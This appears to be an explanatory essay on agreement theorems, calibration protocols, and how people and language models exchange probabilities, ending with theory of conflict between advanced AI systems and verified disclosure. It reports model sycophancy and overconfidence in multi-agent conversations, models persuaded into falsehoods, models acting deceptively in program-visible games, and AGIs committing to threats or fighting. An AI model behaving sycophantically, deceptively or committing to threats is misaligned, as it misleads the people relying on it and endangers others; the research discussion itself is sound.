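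Hanson proved a more general version in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003). A *Bayesian wannabe* is an agent that would like to follow Bayes' rule from a common prior but lacks the computing power. If two such agents agree that their estimates satisfy some easily checked consistency conditions, they can agree to disagree about a quantity only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error that doesn't depend on the state. Hanson announced an earlier draft in a 1997 online post, *Re: Opinions as Evidence*, under the blunter title *Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information*.

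This helps rivals protect their secrets, because they can investigate average errors without revealing any. In the simulation example, an estimate based on 25 runs typically misses the true share by about 0.1, and one based on 2,500 runs by about 0.01. Both sides can work this out without knowing the results of either set of runs, so A has good reason to move most of the way towards B's estimate. General staffs could test their methods similarly by assessing the same invented battles in a limited time and comparing their answers with much longer calculations.

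Such a test might not settle the matter, because a staff that did badly could claim to have been more careful about the real war. Aaronson also points out that Hanson's theorem doesn't show how to reach agreement. Two wannabes who agreed about every quantity that doesn't depend on the state would still need a procedure for agreeing about the war.

### Calibration instead of a common prior

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina and colleagues give a computationally tractable procedure for reaching agreement. It works for agents who discuss many separate cases and learn the outcome of each, and it does not require a common prior. The paper's example is a doctor and a diagnostic program that see different information about each patient.

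On each day there is a new case, and the conversation goes as follows:

1. The program announces a prediction between 0 and 1.
2. The doctor replies with a prediction, the program with a revised one, and so on in turn.
3. They stop when one of them announces a number within ε of the other's last number.
4. Both then observe the outcome y, and the next day begins.

An ordinary forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which it gives probability 0.6 happen 60 per cent of the time. Collina and colleagues require *conversation calibration*, which also takes account of the other party's last announcement. For every round k and every pair of numbers v and v′,

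Σ (v − y) = 0,

where the sum covers the days on which the agent announced v in round k just after the other had announced v′. For example, if we collect all the days on which the doctor said 0.4 in round 2 and the program answered 0.6 in round 3, the event must have happened on 60 per cent of them.

If both agents meet this condition, then over a long enough series of days they come within ε of each other in at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. The proof follows the one for Bayesians, with averages over days in place of averages over the prior:

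1. Take the days on which the announcements in rounds k − 1 and k were v′ and v. Because y averages to v on these days, replacing v′ with v lowers the mean squared error by exactly (v − v′)².
2. If the agents are still more than ε apart, this improvement is greater than ε².
3. If they continued to disagree through round K on more than a fraction δ of the days, the squared error averaged over all days would have fallen by more than Kδε². It cannot fall by more than 1, so K is less than 1/(δε²).

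The condition is much weaker than Bayesian updating because the proof uses only the last two announcements. A perfect Bayesian's estimates are correct on average given the whole conversation. If agents announce multiples of 0.1, there are about 26 billion possible conversations of ten announcements, but only 121 possible pairs of consecutive announcements.

A Bayesian with a correct prior is calibrated in this way whatever the other party does. Other agents can use an algorithm by Collina and colleagues that takes any prediction program, keeps its first prediction in each conversation, and adjusts the later ones using past outcomes to make them approximately calibrated. The algorithm works even if the other party behaves erratically or dishonestly. However, the agreement result requires both parties to be calibrated, and no algorithm can ensure that the doctor is calibrated.

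The method also extends to larger groups. One agent has to be calibrated with respect to each of the others separately, but the others need to be calibrated only with respect to that agent.

#### How outcomes replace the prior

Requiring calibration prevents the rivals from repeating 0.8 and 0.2 forever. Over many conflicts, A's estimate is calibrated only if A wins 80 per cent of the time, and B's only if A wins 20 per cent. They can't both be calibrated, so at least one of them has to change its estimates as the outcomes come in, and the record of outcomes brings them together without a common prior.

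Calibrated agents can agree without using all their information, just as Bayesians can. But by the proof above, talking never increases the mean squared error from one announcement to the next.

The guarantee covers a fraction of the days and doesn't identify which days. Collina and colleagues do obtain a guarantee for a single conversation, but only for two Bayesians who share a correct prior.

#### Whether a single conflict provides enough outcomes

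Two rivals facing a single war have no past conversations to learn from, and even rivals who have clashed often would have too few. If they announce probabilities in multiples of 0.1, it takes about 25 outcomes to learn how often A wins after one particular pair of announcements, with a typical error of 0.1. Doing this for all 121 pairs takes about 3,000 outcomes for one round of the conversation. The algorithm would need fewer, because many pairs would seldom occur and it uses a weaker measure of calibration, but no two countries have fought even a hundred comparable wars.

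A more basic obstacle is that if the rivals agree and hold a lottery, nobody learns who would have won the fight. The doctor and the program, by contrast, find out what was wrong with the patient whether or not they agreed. The rivals observe outcomes only after talks fail, and in those cases their estimates were usually still far apart. Their record would therefore give them almost no evidence of whether the numbers they agree on are calibrated, which is what they most need to know when they choose the lottery's odds.

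The rivals could instead practise on questions whose outcomes don't depend on their decisions, such as the results of military exercises or of wars between other countries. Both could become well calibrated on these questions and learn how far to trust each other's announcements. The theorem would then apply to their conversations about exercises, but not to a conversation about their own war, where a rival that had been honest for years would have the most to gain from lying.

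Later work still needs either repeated outcomes or a known prior. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues keep the repeated setting and extend it from reaching agreement to combining what the two sides know. Bedaywi and colleagues handle a single conversation but assume the probabilities of all possible observations are known in advance.

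## How people and AI systems behave when they exchange probabilities

McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, tested whether people pool information as the theorems predict. Each participant received private information and acted on it. The experimenters then published a summary statistic of everyone's actions, the participants revised their actions, and the cycle repeated. Perfect Bayesians would end up with common knowledge of a shared estimate that uses all the private information.

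One number can carry a lot of information. Suppose five officers each have one report about whether A would win a war, and the reports are equally reliable. Each officer's estimate can take only two values, so the average of the five estimates reveals how many reports were favourable. Every officer can work out the pooled posterior after a single round.

The participants behaved roughly as the model predicts, but they inferred less from the statistic than perfect Bayesians would and pooled only part of their information.

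People can also agree too early while reasoning correctly. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt asked people to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Urn A held two kinds of ball in a 2-to-1 ratio, and urn B held them in the reverse ratio. Each participant in turn saw one ball privately and then announced a guess. If the first two both guess urn A, the odds on A are 4 to 1. A third person whose ball points to urn B still has odds of 2 to 1 on A, so this person guesses A too, as does everyone afterwards. Such cascades formed in most of the rounds where they could start.

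With these odds, one cascade in five settles on the wrong urn, and 20 identical guesses contain no more evidence than the first two. Participants would avoid this by announcing probabilities instead of guesses. The third person would give urn A a probability of 2/3 after drawing a ball that pointed to B and 8/9 after drawing one that pointed to A, so later participants could tell which ball it was.

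### Whether language models have coherent probabilities

Recent experiments use large language models. A language model will give a probability for almost any event, but the agreement theorems apply only if its probabilities come from a single prior that it updates by conditioning.

One can test for this without knowing how any event turned out. Suppose a model gives a 0.3 chance that A wins quickly, 0.3 that A wins slowly and 0.5 that B wins, which add up to 1.1. If the model will buy bets at its own probabilities, someone can sell it a ticket on each outcome that pays $1 if that outcome happens. The seller collects $1.10, pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*. Bruno de Finetti showed that one exists exactly when the probabilities don't fit a single distribution.

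Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about events constructed from stock returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against their answers. They found substantial incoherence, which increased when the events had richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the question could make the incoherence about ten times as large.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven leading models on the law of total probability. If a third country joins A with probability 0.5, and A's chance of winning is 0.8 with its help and 0.3 without it, then A's overall chance has to be

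0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the seven models and was unrelated to how long they reasoned. Persistent incoherence was specific to certain questions, and the answers to those questions were more likely to be wrong. A user could therefore treat persistent incoherence as a warning before the outcome is known.

A Bayesian's successive estimates form a martingale. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that Falck and colleagues (2024) found that language models violate this property on simple artificial data such as coin tosses. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely. That result is for pre-trained models, before the further training that turns them into assistants. Leng and colleagues (2025) linked that further training to overconfidence.

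Two copies of the same model may therefore disagree about the same evidence just because their questions were worded differently. If each of our rivals would lose 0.05 by fighting, a difference in wording that moved one estimate by more than 0.1 could prevent a settlement.

### Models that share a goal

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, study pairs of agents that want the same outcome but see different evidence. Their first task has the same structure as Aaronson's example of a slow dialogue. In terms of a war, A's chance of winning might be

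1/2 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃,

where each b is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One adviser knows b₁ and b₃, the other knows b₂, and both want to predict the winner. Suppose b₁ and b₃ are +1 and b₂ is −1. The table compares a conversation in which they announce probabilities with one in which they announce only the likelier winner.

| Speaker | Announced probability that A wins | Announced winner |
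|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 0.70 | A |
| Second adviser | 0.55 | A |
| First adviser | 0.45 | A |

The probabilities end at 0.45, which uses everything the two advisers know. In the conversation where they exchange only predictions, the second adviser says "A" whatever b₂ is, so the first never learns b₂. Advisers who talk this way back the less likely winner a quarter of the time. Shi and colleagues trained small neural networks on a longer version of this task, and they behaved as the theory predicts.

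Probabilities lose this advantage if the speaker distorts them. Shi and colleagues consider two distortions that are common in language models. One is too much or too little confidence. The other is sycophancy, a tendency to move towards what the other party has just said. If the last announcement was r and the speaker's correct posterior is p, the speaker announces

1/2 + c(p − 1/2) + λ(r − 1/2),

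where c measures confidence and λ measures sycophancy. With c = 0.8 and λ = 0.9, the second adviser announces 0.72 instead of 0.55. The first adviser expects either 0.55 or 0.85, takes 0.72 for the nearer of the two, 0.85, and draws the wrong conclusion about b₂. But a record of past conversations would show that 0.72 after 0.70 always means 0.55. Shi and colleagues therefore train a small program on such records to correct each announcement. This gives the agents the conversation calibration that Collina and colleagues' protocols need.

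They then tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano on 30 mazes of 6 by 6 cells, with ten attempts at each. Two agents each saw a map with half the cells hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. For three of the four models, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves, and GPT-4.1-mini improved only slightly. With the correction, which the program learned from 100 other mazes, every model's average success rate after four rounds was at least double its rate with uncorrected probabilities.

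Some of this gain had little to do with communication. The correct move was down or right 97 per cent of the time. Replacing every recommendation of "up" or "left" with an even split between "down" and "right" worked about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5.

Another way to get a probability from a model is to ask the same question ten times and count how often it gives each answer. This improved GPT-4.1-mini's results but not GPT-5.4-nano's, whose repeated answers were overconfident.

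The agents did worst when they received the other agent's full response, including its reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano then solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 per cent of them when it saw the complete map. A full response is not the same as a full map, so this was not a strict test of pooling, but it suggests that limited agents may get more from a short, reliable message than from a long one.

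Models that debate a factual question in words often converge. Yilun Du and colleagues (2024) found that several copies of a model usually settled on one answer after reading each other's answers, and that this improved accuracy, though the shared answer was sometimes wrong. Convergence alone is weak evidence that the models have weighed each other's information. Wilie and colleagues (2024) found that most models didn't revise their first conclusion when given contradictory information, while Agarwal and Khanna (2025) found that confident, wordy arguments could persuade models of falsehoods. A Bayesian listener would avoid both errors by considering what evidence the other party must have.

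### Agreement that comes from similar training

Language models learn from much of the same text, which should bring their priors closer together but also gives them the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models on one set of test questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong.

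Voting does not remove errors of this kind. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

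*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 forecasting questions about real events. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made little difference to the models' correlation.

If three forecasters make errors of the same average size with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts leaves a fraction

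ρ + (1 − ρ)/3

of the mean squared error. This is about 0.85 for ρ = 0.77 and 0.47 for ρ = 0.2. Consulting all three models therefore removes only about 15 per cent of the squared error, while consulting three people could remove more than half.

Some of the correlation between forecasters' errors may be harmless. If errors are measured against yes-or-no outcomes, two forecasters who both correctly give a fair coin a 1/2 chance of heads are off by 1/2 in the same direction on every toss, so their errors are perfectly correlated.

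Treating similar models as independent can still be a serious mistake. Suppose three models start with a probability of 1/2 that A will win, and each moves to 0.8. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985, but if all three learned the same thing from the same text, the probability should stay at 0.8. A's head of intelligence risked the same mistake, called redundancy neglect, when two analysts shared an informant.

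Correlated errors do not show how good the forecasts are. ForecastBench, a test by Ezra Karger and colleagues, asks forecasters about future events. In its first published results (2025), expert human forecasters beat the best model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have since overtaken the models in that comparison, so those results are weak evidence of how well current systems forecast.

If two rival governments consulted similar models and trusted them, they might get similar odds and settle, which can be useful even if the odds are wrong. But they should not treat the models' agreement as evidence that the odds are right.

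### Models on opposite sides of a contest

Agents with opposed interests are closer to our rivals. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy motions over three rounds. After each speech, each model rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The models were GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 from Google, two DeepSeek models, and Qwen-Max and QwQ-32B from Alibaba.

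The table shows four versions of the experiment, each with 60 debates. The last column shows the minimum combined costs of fighting at which a settlement lottery would exist if two rivals both had the average final estimate.

| Opponents | First estimate (%) | Final estimate (%) | Debates where both ended above 75% | Combined costs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% | 0.67 |
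| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% | 0.50 |
| Copies that see each other's estimates | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% | 0.48 |
| Copies told that each has a 50% chance | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% | 0.14 |

The version where copies see each other's estimates, much as in the standard protocol, is the most relevant to the agreement theorems. The two sides had the same training, and each lacked only the opponent's latest speech. Yet both became more confident, and seeing the opponent's estimate made almost no difference. Similar priors and open announcements are not enough to produce agreement if the agents don't update on what they hear.

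The estimates may not be pure probabilities, because Prasad and Nguyen told the models to treat them as bets in dollars, and a risk-neutral agent with a 60 per cent chance of winning an even bet should stake everything it can. When the models' private reasoning included a probability, it did not match the estimate they gave in 17.6 per cent of cases when copies debated with private estimates and in 20.4 per cent when the opponent could see the estimates. The difference is too small to show that the models were bluffing. The AI judges also often disagreed about who had won, but detecting the overconfidence does not require a verdict, because two opponents cannot both have a 75 per cent chance of winning.

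Prasad and Nguyen found that it helped to ask the models to consider why the opponent might win. With that instruction, the average estimate rose only from 67 to 70 per cent during the debate.

Human debaters are overconfident too. Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep (2007) found that American college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65 per cent on average, although their estimates varied much more than the models' did. Two rivals who each gave that estimate would settle only if their combined costs were at least 0.30.

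All ten models in the experiment are now old. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have overtaken those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and may judge their chances of winning better. A debate also differs from a war because losing has no consequences for the models and they cannot settle instead. No study seems to have tested AI systems in the rivals' position, where each side estimates the outcome of its own conflict, hears the other's estimate, and then chooses between fighting and settling.

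### Why advanced AI systems might fight

Without such experiments, work on conflict between more advanced systems relies on theory. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. One part of that work, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, covers the possible causes. Rational systems might fight because they have private information they won't or can't disclose, cannot commit to a settlement (such as the result of a lottery), or have committed to incompatible demands.

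Incompatible demands can cause a war even between rivals who agree about their strength. Suppose both put A's chance of winning at 1/2 and each would lose 0.05 by fighting. Any lottery that gives A a chance between 0.45 and 0.55 is at least as good for both as war. But if A has irrevocably committed to refuse any lottery that gives it a chance below 0.53, and B to refuse any that gives A a chance above 0.47, they will fight. Each commitment could have been reasonable when neither side knew what the other would do.

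Advanced AI systems might be better than governments at avoiding such wars. They could let an opponent inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor that carries out a treaty. Clifton gives several reasons why this might not be enough:

- Systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can make themselves transparent or inspect each other.
- A system that spends time designing a more transparent successor could fall behind its rivals.
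- The only way to find out how willing a very complex system is to fight might be to run expensive simulations of it.

Preferences also matter. A spiteful system counts its opponent's losses partly as a gain, so by its own standards it loses less from fighting and will accept fewer lotteries. Clifton also warns that making systems better able to commit could increase the losses from conflict, for example by encouraging them to commit to carrying out threats.

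### Proving strength without revealing weaknesses

Disclosure is *verified* if the other side can check it, which makes a false claim impossible. In the earlier example, A is strong or weak with equal probability and B makes a single offer. B offers A a 0.25 chance of the prize, and a strong A fights. If A could prove its strength to inspectors, a weak A could not fake the proof, so B would offer a strong A 0.65 and there would be no war.

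When sides can have many levels of strength, disclosure can spread from the strongest to the weaker ones. The strongest side discloses so that its opponent won't underestimate it. Opponents then take silence as a sign that a side is not the strongest, so the next strongest has a reason to disclose too, and so on. Economists call this *unravelling*.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, studied verifiable and unverifiable messages in the laboratory. In theory, letting senders commit in advance to a rule for what they will reveal makes unverifiable messages more informative, because senders can bind themselves to be truthful, but it also lets senders of verifiable messages withhold information that unravelling would otherwise force them to disclose. Participants mostly reacted in the predicted directions, though not all of them followed the theory.

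The ability to disclose can hurt the side that has it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system's ability to prove a defender's strength makes the defender worse off on average, because an attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness. The same can happen to our rivals. If A is strong with probability 0.85 and cannot prove it, B's best offer is 0.65, which A accepts whether it is strong or weak. If A can prove its strength and B treats silence as weakness, a weak A gets only 0.25, so A's average falls from 0.65 to 0.59. Before learning whether it is strong, A would therefore prefer to give up the ability to disclose.

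Inspections may also reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, add a hidden weak point to Slantchev and Tarar's model of war. B knows that A's weak point is in one of two places, but B would lose more from a sneak attack on the wrong place than it would gain from one on the right place, so it doesn't launch one while it has to guess. An inspector who measures A's strength also learns where the weak point is, so a strong A may refuse inspection even if this means war.

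In their solution, A discloses its information only if B has already committed not to exploit it. Each side submits a program that can read the other side's program. If both programs follow the agreed rules, the two sides reveal everything and carry out the agreed settlement. A side whose program breaks the rules learns nothing and faces punishment.

The agreed settlement can be a lottery in which A's chance of the prize equals its chance of winning a fight, an arrangement that Clifton also describes. If A is equally likely to be strong or weak, the payoffs in our example are:

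| | Payoff from fighting | Payoff from the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Strong A | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Weak A | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| B, on average | 0.45 | 0.50 |

War never happens, and everyone does better than they would by fighting. No procedure could guarantee this without verification. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove more generally that, with these programs, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each side gets at least as much as it could expect while the others were punishing it.

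Programs that respond to each other can get stuck if each waits for the other's decision. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε, using a shared random signal so that they do so together. An agent that deviates can then gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest possible payoff, which is about 2 per cent of that payoff when ε = 0.01.

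AI systems could keep other secrets safe by placing copies of themselves in a secure "box". The copies would inspect each other's full code and report only what both sides had agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that this requires more transparency than any current AI system or human institution has. A has to show that the code it shares controls its behaviour, and systems from different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that revealing source code may be impractical. Access to code doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language models played games with visible programs and behaved both cooperatively and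 deceptively.

### What verification cannot settle

Verified disclosure deals with dishonesty and private information, but a lottery weighted by A's chance of winning works only if both sides agree on that chance after seeing the evidence. DiGiovanni and Clifton ensure this by assuming a common prior. Nayebi notes that an influential model of machines learning what people want also implicitly assumes a common prior. For the rivals whose priors give A chances of 0.8 and 0.2, inspection would confirm that both are sincere but would not resolve their disagreement.

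Inspection might still reduce such a disagreement indirectly. Hanson thinks agents should ask where their priors came from, and an AI system's training records could show this. If the systems found that their disagreement came from one set of historical data, they could discuss how reliable the data was, though they might disagree about that too.

Disclosure also solves only part of the problem of limited computation. The rivals who had run different parts of the same simulation could verify and combine their results, but neither could disclose a strategy that nobody had thought of. Similarly, an inspector with a complete copy of a neural network can't tell from it how the network would behave in every situation. If a system's estimate changes with irrelevant details in the question, as Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest it can, the system has no single probability to disclose.
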